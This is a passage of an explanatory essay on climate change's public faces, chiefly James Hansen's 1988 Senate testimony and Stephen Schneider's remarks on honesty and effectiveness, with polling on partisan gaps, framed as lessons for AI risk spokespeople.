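# Climate advocacy's public faces and what their record suggests for AI risk spokespeople

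## What public faces do and how their effect is measured

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, ice and sea level. People cause it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Scientists had worked on the problem for decades before most Americans heard of it. In 1981, 38% of American adults told pollsters they had heard or read about the "greenhouse effect", according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025). By 2006, 91% had heard of global warming, as the political scientist Deborah Guber reports in *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013).

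Over roughly the same period, a few people became public faces of climate change. A public face is someone the public and the press treat as standing for an issue, whether or not anyone appointed them. Examples include James Hansen, the scientist who testified to the US Senate in the hot summer of 1988; Al Gore, the politician who became the issue's messenger; and Greta Thunberg, the Swedish schoolgirl who started the school strikes.

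The issue also split Americans by party. In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. In March 2026 the figures were 82% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Climate change thus became both famous and partisan while a few people spoke for it, which raises the question of how much they contributed to either change. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers are now public faces of AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, including loss of human control. The climate record could help people decide who should speak about that danger, and to whom.

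### Roles and outcomes

Public faces do different jobs. An expert witness tells lawmakers and the public what the evidence shows, and people listen because the speaker knows the subject. A politician can turn a concern into bills and campaign promises, but audiences also associate them with a party. A moral witness has neither expertise nor office and speaks from a personal stake, like a child who will live with the results of other people's decisions. Other speakers are credible because they belong to the group they address, such as a Republican talking to Republicans or an evangelical talking to evangelicals.

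One person can hold two of these roles, and the audience may not see the speaker in the intended one. In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists announced that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could bring years of cold and dark. Their most prominent spokesman was Carl Sagan, whom the public knew mainly as a popularizer of astronomy, and the group openly hoped to strengthen the movement for cutting nuclear arsenals. According to the American Institute of Physics, one could usually guess from the start what people thought of the climate prediction from their views on disarmament. This is a historian's judgment based on no polling, but it suggests that the scientific claim became politically divisive almost at once. Scientists took the risk, according to the same history, because a senator who brushed off a visiting academic might pay attention after seeing that academic on television.

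Three outcomes matter for judging what any of these people achieved: trust, the partisan gap and policy uptake.

Trust is how expert and honest an audience judges a whole group to be, such as climate scientists. Credibility is the same judgment about a single speaker. Listeners may dismiss one outspoken scientist and still trust the profession. In April 2026, 71% of registered voters said they trusted climate scientists as a source of information about global warming, compared with 63% for television weather reporters and 46% for national news organizations, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

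The partisan gap is the difference between the shares of the two parties' supporters who hold a view, and polarization is the growth of that gap over time. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the same April survey, 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans wanted global warming to be a high priority for the president and Congress, a gap of 73 points. The shares who supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant were 94% and 56%, and the shares who supported paying farmers to store more carbon in their soil were 95% and 85%. A claim that a public face polarized the country therefore means little unless we know which opinion it refers to.

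Policy uptake covers the bills, laws, treaties and party platforms that follow a campaign, whether or not the campaign caused them. Congress has passed large environmental laws with support from both parties. The Senate approved the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act without one vote against, and the House passed further amendments in 1990 by 401 to 25. Jim Inhofe, a cosponsor in 1990, threw a snowball on the Senate floor 25 years later, as a senator, to mock global warming. Guber (2017) describes both the votes and the snowball in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, a review of the research. Governments can also undo what they have adopted, so a law in force a year after a famous speech may be gone a decade later. Kennedy and Pula (2026) point out in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* that the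 Trump administration has pulled out of international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions.

### How voters take positions from leaders

Few people have the time to study atmospheric physics. In a 1997 poll cited in Guber's review, 38% of respondents failed to identify the greenhouse effect as an environmental danger from a short list, instead choosing an advance in agriculture or an architectural style. People in that position look for someone they trust and adopt that person's opinion.

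In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known account of how this borrowing works. He starts from the premise that people rarely hold fixed opinions on specific issues and instead assemble an answer when asked. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, break the process into three steps: receive, accept and sample.

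- **Receive.** The more attention people pay to an issue, the more political messages about it reach them and make sense to them.
- **Accept.** People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A well-informed partisan keeps the friendly messages and throws out the hostile ones. A poorly informed person generally accepts whatever gets through.
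- **Sample.** When a pollster calls, people average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

A made-up example shows how this produces a partisan split. Suppose Democratic leaders send out five messages urging action on warming and Republican leaders send out five against it. An attentive Democrat hears all ten, accepts the first five and answers "very worried". An attentive Republican also hears all ten, accepts the other five and answers "not at all". Somebody who barely follows politics hears one of each, accepts both and gives an answer in between. Now suppose leaders of both parties urge action. Neither attentive partisan hears a partisan cue to reject the messages, so both end up worried. This is why Zaller expects the public to divide along party lines when leaders divide, and to respond largely regardless of ideology when leaders agree.

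A party cue is a signal from a party's leading figures that tells voters which position belongs to which side. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012), a reassessment of Zaller's book after twenty years, allows that the sender need not hold office and can be a recognized spokesperson of the left or right, such as the singer Bono or the radio host Rush Limbaugh. A climate campaigner whom the public places on one side can also send party cues, as a senator can.

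Zaller's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favorable to the war because the pro-war message was louder and reached them, while highly informed liberals turned against it as they picked up a new antiwar message. If people had simply been reasoning their way to a conclusion, it is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions. The federal budget deficit is a cruder example. In 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem. By 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to do so. In both years, the best-informed partisans differed most.

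An out-group cue is a party cue from the side a voter opposes, and it can push the voter the other way. Zaller's second step explains part of this. To resist a message, people have to know that it comes from the wrong side, and they usually know which side a well-known politician is on. They have much less to go on with a scientist who has no party label, at least until somebody attaches one. Group loyalty also adds to the effect. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, used survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election to test whether naming Barack Obama or John McCain changed partisans' opinions. Nicholson (2014), in a summary for general readers also titled *Polarizing Cues*, traces some opposition to policies to dislike of the other party's leaders and warns that presidents will meet resistance "simply because of their party affiliation". Division among leaders may also change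 how people handle cues in general. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, studied this with two survey experiments, which Guber's review cites as evidence that partisans become more stubborn in their beliefs.

Zaller has since qualified the account. The 1992 book gave scientific experts a leading part in starting new political issues, but Zaller now thinks activists and interest groups matter more, because they fight their way into a party's nominating coalition and make its candidates take a position. Leaders also guess what voters will want and adjust their cues to suit, so influence runs both ways. And partisans may adopt a position from their leaders without giving it much weight when they vote. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it", as Zaller puts it. If that holds for climate change, a public face could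 change poll results a good deal while having very little effect on elections.

When the parties took opposite sides on abortion, some well-informed people who cared about the issue changed their opinion, and others changed their party. Both changes widen the partisan gap, and ordinary polls cannot distinguish them because each poll uses a fresh sample.

### The American partisan gap since 1990

Guber compared three Gallup polls, from 1990, 2000 and 2010, with about 900 respondents each in the main analysis. Gallup asked how much people personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, and Guber added the answers into a scale from 0 to 18. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents were about equally worried, and a liberal Democrat scored 1.03 points higher than a conservative Republican, holding age, education, income, race and gender constant. This gap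 grew to 2.13 points in 2000 and 4.46 in 2010. By 2010, global warming divided the parties more than any other problem Gallup asked about, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration.

More recent polls on global warming alone continue the trend. The percentages below are shares of each party's supporters.

| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
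| Effects have already begun | 1998 | 46 | 47 | −1 | Guber |
| Effects have already begun | 2008 | 76 | 41 | 35 | Guber |
| Effects have already begun | 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 | Gallup |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72 | 52 | 20 | Gallup |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2026 | 90 | 28 | 62 | Gallup |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 2016 | 66 | 20 | 46 | Kennedy and Pula |
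| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 2026 | 75 | 21 | 54 | Kennedy and Pula |

The last two rows come from the Pew Research Center, which offers respondents more answer choices than Gallup does and counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters. The direction of the two pollsters' results can therefore be compared, but not the levels.

Between 1998 and 2008 the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether warming had begun grew by 36 points, and 30 of those came from Democrats becoming more convinced. From 2008 to 2026 Republicans moved more, falling 13 points while Democrats rose 6. A backlash is movement of an audience away from the position a messenger argues for, so only the Republican decline could count as one. Even among Republicans, not every measure moved in that direction. The share who worry a great deal about warming fell to 6% in 2026, the lowest Gallup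 has recorded, but the share who said the news exaggerates the problem also fell, from 78% a year earlier to 71%.

Another of Guber's findings fits Zaller's account. In 2010, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said the same worried less than other Republicans. If facts alone determined worry, better understanding should have moved both groups in the same direction. This evidence calls for caution because respondents rated their own understanding, and because a study of the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, had found the opposite pattern, with people who knew little following their trusted leaders most closely.

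### What each kind of evidence can show

None of these figures reveals what any one person did. Researchers have four main ways of trying to find out.

The simplest measure is a before-and-after poll, in which pollsters ask the same question on either side of an event. It shows how far opinion moved and roughly when, but it cannot separate the event's effect from that of everything else happening in the same months. Between 2007 and 2010, for example, the share of Americans worrying a great deal about global warming dropped 13 points to 28%. In those years a deep recession set in, somebody leaked climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia, and in early 2010 heavy snowstorms hit Washington. Guber checked other environmental problems and found that worry about air and water pollution had fallen along a similar path. Annoyance with a climate campaigner does not explain that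 decline well, so at least part of the drop in concern about global warming must have had a broader cause.

Weather makes the effect of public faces particularly hard to measure, because they tend to get attention when it is hot. In Gallup polls, solid majorities of Americans reported unusually warm winters in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and each time the share who worried a great deal about warming was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. Guber's review also cites an experiment in which belief in climate change varied with the temperature of the room where people filled in the questionnaire.

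Robert Brulle and two colleagues combined 74 polls from 2002 to 2010 and correlated public concern about climate change with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy on both sides and the behavior of Congress. As Guber summarizes the results, statements by congressional Democrats went with higher concern and Republican votes with lower concern, and these were the two strongest associations. This is the best reason to think party leaders affect public concern more than weather or news does. But this is only a correlation, and if politicians adjust to voters, as Zaller now believes, some of the influence runs from the public to Congress.

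In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different messages and compare their answers. When the message is the same and only the speaker differs, the difference in responses is called a messenger effect. Because respondents are assigned at random, neither the weather nor the recession can explain the difference. But the experiments are less realistic, because respondents usually see the message once, with nobody arguing against it, and already have an opinion of any speaker famous enough to be worth testing. In a summary quoted by Guber, Riley Dunlap and colleagues found that dozens of studies on rewording climate messages showed modest effects that seldom lasted beyond the questionnaire. Survey experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of seeing a person on the news for years, which is most of what being a public face involves.

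A natural experiment uses chance variation in the world. In the standard example, rain keeps some people away from a protest for reasons unrelated to local politics, so researchers can compare towns where it rained that day with otherwise similar towns that stayed dry. This method is closer to real events than a survey experiment, but the rain comparison isolates the effect of a bigger local crowd. It can't measure the effect of a famous person on national television, who reaches both groups of towns.

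The effect of organized opposition is even harder to separate out. Conservative foundations and fossil fuel companies were campaigning against environmental regulation before the best-known climate spokespeople had a national audience, as the American Institute of Physics describes, and they fought the Kyoto Protocol through the 1990s. Some of that opposition would have happened whoever spoke for the climate, but some was a response to the speakers. It is unclear whether to attribute the damage from that response to the opponents or, indirectly, to the speakers. Meanwhile, the parties were moving apart on nearly everything else. Views of the environment now swing with the party in the White House. In March 2026, 60% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought environmental quality was improving, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*.

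## James Hansen, the scientist who testified

James Hansen wrote his dissertation on the climate of Venus and worked on a NASA Venus project, then gave up that work to build a computer model of the Earth's climate at the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a small NASA laboratory in New York that he came to direct. In 1981 one of his papers put the greenhouse effect on the front page of The New York Times for the first time, according to the American Institute of Physics. He became a public face of climate change only on 23 June 1988, when he told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. He had testified on the same subject in 1986 and 1987, but hardly anybody had noticed.

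### Three testimonies

In *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (2013), the rhetoric scholar Richard Besel compares Hansen's three appearances to find out why only the last one had a lasting effect. He starts from the observation that scientists addressing each other begin with their methods and hedge their claims, while adaptations of the same work for the public usually put the conclusions first and drop most of the hedges.

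In June 1986 Hansen addressed a subcommittee chaired by Senator John Chafee as if its members were fellow scientists. He opened with the capabilities and limitations of climate models. Chafee had to ask him to slow down, and then to explain what the green on his map meant. Hansen told the senators that they could not trust the map's regional details, and that "a number of qualifications and caveats must accompany the results". When Chafee asked what he would do about warming if he were king, Hansen replied that he would like to understand the problem better before ordering anything dramatic.

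Hansen's November 1987 testimony, before a committee chaired by Senator Tim Wirth, had fewer caveats but followed the same order. He promised to summarize his results, then spent much of his time on scenarios for future emissions and offered a "guess" about which one the world was following. Other witnesses also raised doubts, including Clarence Brown, the deputy secretary of commerce, who told the senators that nobody had yet confirmed any direct climate change from carbon dioxide.

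In 1988 Hansen gave his three conclusions straight after thanking the chairman:

1. The Earth was warmer than at any time since people began measuring temperature with instruments.
2. The warming was now large enough to ascribe to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. The greenhouse effect was already large enough to change the probability of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

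He then connected his first chart to a fact the senators knew, that the four warmest years on record had all come in the 1980s. He left the need for better models to a single sentence at the end.

Hansen and Wirth also planned the occasion. After the rainy November hearing, Hansen argued that people would pay attention to global warming only when it was hot, and Wirth's staff scheduled the next hearing for June. Wirth put Hansen first in case the television crews left early. In *1988*, from a draft of his memoir, Hansen (2021) recalls phoning the environmentalist Rafe Pomerance the day before to make sure of good press coverage, because he was going to make "a pretty strong statement". He also wrote a line for the media, saying it was time to "stop waffling so much" and say that the evidence was pretty strong. He forgot to use it in the hearing and gave it to reporters afterwards.

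Hansen's 1988 testimony got far more coverage than the earlier two. The Washington Post ran one article on the 1986 testimony and nothing on the 1987 one, and The New York Times covered neither. In 1988 the Times put Hansen on its front page, chose a line of his as its quotation of the day, and was still referring to the speech in December. He appeared on at least a dozen national television programs.

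Besel grants that the weather and the politics helped, but thinks the change in Hansen's language mattered most. His comparison of 1987 and 1988 cannot establish that, because the season, the weather and the speaking order changed along with the wording. In Besel's favor, five other witnesses addressed the same committee on the same afternoon as Hansen and got much less attention, so the heat alone does not explain the headlines. But they spoke after Hansen, and he made the strongest claim. Hansen had also made strong claims before 1988. The American Institute of Physics quotes his group from the earlier hearings as confidently stating that major greenhouse climate changes "are a certainty". Those were forecasts, whereas in 1988 he said that the change had already arrived, which is easier to put in a headline.

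### What "99 percent" referred to

Hansen's well-known 99 percent figure concerned only whether recent warming was a real trend or chance. In his oral statement, transcribed in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he told the senators that the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average. Warming of that size had about a 1% probability of happening by chance, he said, so "with 99 percent confidence" they could call it "a real warming trend".

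Hansen gives the arithmetic behind the 99% in his memoir. Global temperature typically strays from its thirty-year average by about 0.13°C in a given year (the standard deviation). A warming of 0.4°C is about three times that, and if yearly variations follow a bell curve, chance alone will rarely produce a departure that large. The calculation assumes that thirty years are enough to show how much temperature varies naturally. If it also drifts naturally over longer periods, a chance warming of 0.4°C is more likely and the 99% is too high.

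Hansen needed a second argument to identify the cause of the warming. He said the amount of warming matched what his model predicted from greenhouse gases, and that some details fitted too. For example, the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as it should when greenhouse gases increase. He told the committee that this signal was "at best just beginning to emerge" and that more data were needed. He did not give a percentage for his confidence in the cause, but he called the case very strong and said that in his opinion "the greenhouse effect has been detected".

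Reporters almost immediately merged the two claims, applying Hansen's 99% confidence in the warming to its cause as well. The Associated Press story of that day, which Associated Press (2018) republished for the thirtieth anniversary, gives Hansen only a 1% chance of being wrong in blaming the warming on man-made gases. Hansen's supporters did the same. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, defending him to a House subcommittee in May 1989, described the 99% as covering both the warming and the role of greenhouse gases; his testimony appears as a chapter in *Global Warming*. Three decades later RealClimate (2018), a blog written by climate scientists, still described Hansen as 99% sure he was seeing the effects of human-caused warming. This was the version his colleagues heard about, and many of them thought it premature to attribute the warming to greenhouse gases.

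### How a probability became a drought

Hansen's third conclusion was about the odds of hot summers, heat waves and droughts. He defined a "hot" summer as one at least as warm as those in the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in that period was 33%. His model put the chance for Washington at 55 to 70% by the 1990s, and he estimated 40 to 60% for the late 1980s. He also told the committee that the greenhouse effect made heat waves and droughts more likely in the Southeast and Midwest, "even though we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect".

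That was a fine distinction to draw in June 1988, when the Midwest was in a severe drought and Washington had reached 101°F the day before the hearing. By Hansen's account, most stories, including those on television, said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. But the Associated Press opened its story by saying that the current drought could not be blamed on warming, and Hansen thought the front-page report in the Times was accurate. The Times report, a copy of which is on the blog MasterResource, still gave readers some reason to connect the two. It quoted another witness, the climate modeler Syukuro Manabe, who considered natural variability the likely main cause of the drought but said warming was probably "aggravating" it.

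Months of news coverage also encouraged the misreading. Magazines and newscasts ran pictures of dying crops, forest fires and a hurricane next to stories about greenhouse gases, and Schneider thought that a reader without scientific training could hardly have concluded anything except that the gases caused the damage. Hansen tried to correct the impression on a Sunday news program with a pair of large dice. One die, for the old climate, had two red sides for hot summers, two blue for cool ones and two white for average ones. The other, for the end of the century, had four red sides, which made a hot summer more likely but did not explain any particular one.

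The correction did not spread as widely as the original story, and scientists reacted to what they had seen in the news. Schneider calls what followed an artificial debate. In September 1988, during a workshop on temperature records at the National Academy of Sciences, Kevin Trenberth and colleagues announced calculations that traced the drought to unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific. The press then ran headlines saying the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought after all, as though Hansen had said it had. In his own article, Trenberth agreed with Hansen that warming could make such droughts more frequent.

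Hansen was partly at fault, as he acknowledges in his memoir. He had told the senators that the Atlantic off the East Coast would warm more slowly than the land, creating a pressure pattern that would push hot air north and cause drought in the Midwest. His model did not simulate changes in ocean circulation, so it could not support such a specific claim. Later models that did simulate them showed that part of the ocean warming faster than average. Jerome Namias, the most respected weather forecaster in the country, was furious. When colleagues asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a National Academy meeting, he refused, partly because he feared that an admission of even a minor flaw would make the news and cast doubt on everything else.

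### Awareness and the 1988 bills

Historians often measure Hansen's effect by the share of Americans who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect.

| When | Share who had heard or read of it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 38% | American Institute of Physics |
| September 1988 | 58% | American Institute of Physics |
| Months after the testimony | 68% | Grist |
| 1989 | 79% | Besel |

The two figures for 1988 conflict. The lower one, 58%, is safer because it is dated to a specific month, while Grist (2008), an environmental news site, gives no date for its poll and places the hearing five days too late.

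Even the rise from 38% to 58% is weak evidence of Hansen's influence, because seven years separate the two polls and awareness was already growing. According to the National Academies, a national poll by Cambridge Reports found that less than half of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1982, and a similar poll found awareness rising by 1986. The American Institute of Physics estimates that roughly half the public knew of the problem at the start of summer 1988. If that is correct, only about eight points of the rise came between then and September. Those months also included the drought, the fires in Yellowstone National Park and a conference in Toronto where climate scientists called for immediate cuts in greenhouse gases. A larger rise came over the following year, after the heat had ended. The polls may also differ in wording and methods, so small changes between them mean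 little.

Press coverage shows more clearly what changed. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. The number of magazine articles on climate tripled between spring and fall and then stayed at about that level for years. Hansen's testimony started this surge, and the drought and fires helped sustain it. Several years of news about the ozone hole, acid rain and nuclear winter had already taught people that human activity could damage the atmosphere.

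After Hansen's testimony, members of Congress introduced some 32 climate bills by the end of the year, and George H. W. Bush, campaigning for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". According to Grist, none of the bills became law. The testimony was very successful at drawing attention, but within a year it had failed as a campaign for legislation.

### Colleagues' objections and the fate of the projections

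In May 1989 Hansen drove to a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, whose agenda centered on his testimony from the year before. Richard Kerr covered it for the journal *Science* in an article titled "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Kerr reported that the other scientists all criticized Hansen, less because they thought him demonstrably wrong than because he "fails to hedge his conclusions with the appropriate qualifiers". One told Kerr that most people at the meeting would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably there. Another was bothered by having a scientist "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Hansen chose these quotations for his memoir, so they may flatter him, but they are hard to read as a rejection of his conclusion.

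Hansen also faced substantive objections. Cities had grown up around many of the thermometers, and cities are warmer than the countryside. Tom Karl, a government expert on temperature records, and the British climatologist Phil Jones found that Hansen's group had overestimated warming in the United States by about 0.3°C. Schneider applied that correction to the whole world, a deliberately harsh assumption, and still got about 0.5°C of warming over a century instead of Hansen's 0.8°C. But he thought scientists would need another decade, possibly two, to be sure they had detected the greenhouse effect.

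Part of the disagreement was about what a scientist should do when the evidence is good but incomplete. Hansen later told an interviewer that he had weighed the consequences of being wrong against the consequences of not talking. His colleagues' habits reflected different incentives. Hansen argues that a researcher who raises a false alarm suffers for it in peer review and grant applications, while nobody punishes one who waits too long.

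Hansen turned out to be right on the main question, whether greenhouse warming had been detected, and the climate blog RealClimate agreed in a 2018 review. His temperature forecasts were somewhat too warm. They came from a model run under three scenarios: fast growth in greenhouse gases (A), slower growth (B) and cuts so drastic that the gases would stop accumulating by 2000 (C). The model's climate sensitivity, meaning the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 4.2°C. RealClimate estimated that a sensitivity of around 3.6°C, about a seventh lower, would have matched the observed trend better, though it cautioned that short-term warming does not scale exactly with sensitivity. RealClimate is a sympathetic judge, because one of its main writers, Gavin Schmidt, succeeded Hansen as head of his institute. But anyone can check the forecasts against public temperature records,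 and an error of that size is modest for a forecast made thirty years ahead on 1980s computers.

### The 1989 edit and the climate treaty

Hansen's next Senate testimony had more visible political consequences. In May 1989 Al Gore, then a senator who had been promoting climate hearings for years, invited him to testify about climate models. As a federal employee, Hansen had to submit his text for review, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent back three changes, which Hansen (2024) reproduces in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*. The first added a paragraph, written as if by Hansen, telling senators to view his results as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". The second added a sentence saying it was scientifically unknown how much of the increase in greenhouse gases came from human activity. Hansen had written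 that many policies to slow the growth of carbon dioxide would make economic sense anyway, and the third change made the text endorse only policies that did.

Hansen made one small change that OMB had approved, left the rest in, and faxed Gore, suggesting that he ask about the first insertion at the hearing. Gore did. He had also told The New York Times, which ran the story on its front page that morning. In the hearing transcript, *Climate Surprises*, Hansen (1989) accepts that the government may review what its employees say about policy and objects only to "being forced to alter the science". Gore accused the administration of science fraud and of being scared of the truth. Hansen interrupted to correct him: "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion."

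The story led the evening news. Within the week the White House announced that Bush would call a meeting on global warming and that the United States would seek a climate treaty, which his chief of staff, John Sununu, had been resisting. Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and the Senate ratified it that October without opposition. The convention commits countries to the aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate.

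The sequence is suggestive, but most of the case for cause and effect comes from Hansen, who gives Gore much of the credit for pressing Bush. In "Losing Earth", the journalist Nathaniel Rich attributes the change to discussions inside the administration between Sununu and William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Hansen also concedes that preparations for the Rio summit began before Bush took office, that the administration fought to weaken any agreement there, and that Gro Brundtland of Norway deserves more credit than anyone. Publicity probably made it harder for the administration to stay out of a treaty that other governments were already discussing. It didn't help Hansen explain that warming makes both droughts and floods worse, and he complained that reporters cared only about the censorship.

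### Return as an activist

After the hearing, Hansen decided to leave public life. He disliked television interviews and passed requests to Schneider and Michael Oppenheimer, another witness from 1988. He was fairly quiet through most of the 1990s, while industry groups fought the Kyoto Protocol.

Hansen came into conflict with the government again in the mid-2000s. His institute had long published its monthly temperature figures with little fuss. As 2005 became a contender for the warmest year on record, reporters began writing stories directly from the data, bypassing NASA's public affairs office. After one such story in The Washington Post, the office approved no further interview requests, according to a colleague at the institute writing on RealClimate (2006). Hansen took his complaint to The New York Times in January 2006. Gavin (2006) noted in *Hansen in the New York Times* that Sherwood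 Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, soon weighed in.

Hansen nearly lost that support. Speaking on a panel about restrictions on government scientists, he said it seemed "more like Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union than the United States". David Goldston, the committee's chief of staff, normally defended him but rebuked him for the comparison in a discussion afterwards, the magazine The Scientist reported. This is a small piece of evidence, but Goldston, an ally in a Republican office, objected to the rhetoric and not to the science.

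Hansen's rhetoric became stronger. In June 2008, on the twentieth anniversary of his testimony, he called for the heads of large fossil fuel companies to stand trial for "high crimes against humanity and nature". He described coal trains as "death trains". Police arrested him on 23 June 2009 at a protest against a coal company's mountaintop removal mining, according to the Zinn Education Project's *James Hansen Testified to Senate About Climate Change*. They arrested him again in 2011 outside the White House at a protest against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. In 1986 he would not say what he would do as king, but he now had detailed policies. He wanted a rising fee on coal, oil and gas, collected from the companies that extract or import them, with all the money paid out in equal shares to the public. He also wanted more nuclear power, and in 2013 he and three other climate scientists wrote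 an open letter asking environmental groups to drop their opposition to it. These positions do not fit neatly with either party's. Returning the fee to households addresses the conservative complaint that climate policy feeds the government, while many environmentalists who admired his arrests disliked his support for reactors.

In 2025 Hansen and colleagues argued that global warming had accelerated, partly because new rules for ship fuel had cut pollution that reflects sunlight, and that climate sensitivity was about 4.5°C, well above the usual central estimate of 3°C. They considered the international goal of keeping warming below 2°C dead. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who was not involved, thought the paper useful but placed its estimates at the high end of the evidence, close to a worst case. Other scientists had also criticized Hansen in 1989, but most of them shared his conclusion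 and thought he had stated it too soon. Many researchers now think his estimate of climate sensitivity is too high.

### Did activism cost him influence?

Hansen kept the respect of his profession. The American Meteorological Society gave him its Carl-Gustaf Rossby Research Medal in 2009, the year of his first arrest, and he won the Sophie Prize and the Blue Planet Prize in 2010, according to his curriculum vitae at Columbia University (2024). His standing in politics is harder to judge. At the anniversary hearing in 2008, the Democratic representative Edward Markey called him "a hero", according to Columbia Magazine. The same week, the conservative-leaning blog Outside the Beltway called him apparently the most intemperate of the global warming alarmists, worse than Gore. Praise from one side and ridicule from the other can attach a party label to a scientist who had none, though two reactions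 cannot show how many voters noticed.

The public's reaction to Hansen is the least known part of his record. Hostility to greenhouse warnings began well before he turned to protest. In September 1989, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) was already collecting headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria". Yet in 1998, ten years after his testimony, Republicans and Democrats were still equally likely to say that warming had begun, so the testimony cannot have split the parties on that question by itself. The gap opened over the following decade. Hansen was silent for part of that decade but was campaigning by its end. He returned at about the same time as Gore, who was far better known.

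No study has tracked how far Americans trusted Hansen before and after he became an activist, or tested whether his arrests changed anyone's mind about climate change. Experiments on scientists who advocate policies give only indirect evidence, because their participants judge unfamiliar researchers, without a twenty-year record like Hansen's to consider. Any damage to Hansen's credibility may also have been small because few people knew who he was, although the greenhouse effect was much better known.

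## Stephen Schneider and the credibility of scientists who take sides

When James Hansen withdrew from television in 1989, he passed interview requests to Stephen Schneider. Schneider also had doubts about such interviews, and *Discover* magazine printed them that October. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. That requires public support, and so "loads of media coverage". "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simple, dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

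Schneider (1996) later explained in APS News, the American Physical Society's newsletter, that nobody on television gets enough time to go through the caveats, which he called being honest, or to describe every plausible threat, which he called being effective. Any short answer has to leave out something important, as the confusion over Hansen's 99 percent had shown.

Schneider suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, as Hansen's colored dice did. He also suggested writing about the subject at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people who wanted the caveats could look them up, though this helps only those curious enough to do so. Finally, he wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a value choice. He had no evidence about how the public treats a scientist who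 goes on to say what to do.

### A quotation without its last line

Schneider complained that critics almost always left out the last sentence of the passage and the phrase "double ethical bind". ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reports that the Detroit News cut parts of the passage for an editorial attacking him. The Economist dropped the last line during an argument over Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, and offered the rest as evidence that some media-conscious scientists had an attitude that worked against the truth. Loder's *Sorry Stephen* (2010) reprints that version. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider in APS News as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth" to get publicity, which Schneider never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print, and the newsletter gave Schneider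 space to reply.

The full quotation did not satisfy everyone. *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, a letter to APS News, argued that Simon's invented line was a crude overstatement but still captured what Schneider thought. The first commenter on Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), a blog post that traced the quotation to its source, saw no substantial difference between the cut and complete versions.

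Schneider's wording left room for these critics' reading. "We have to" can describe a pressure on scientists or recommend giving in to it, and talking about balancing honesty against effectiveness seems to allow that a scientist might give up some honesty. The last sentence is the best evidence against that reading, so cutting it changed the meaning. Many readers saw his complaint about soundbites in this shortened form, but nobody seems to have measured how many of them trusted him less as a result.

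### Six messages from a fictional scientist

Many scientists who stayed out of public debate had a simpler fear than Schneider's, that the public would stop trusting a scientist who engaged in policy advocacy. Policy advocacy means arguing for a specific measure, as distinct from reporting findings or supporting a party. John Kotcher had seen this fear at first hand as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences. In the summer of 2014 he and colleagues at George Mason University tested it in a survey experiment, which they published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

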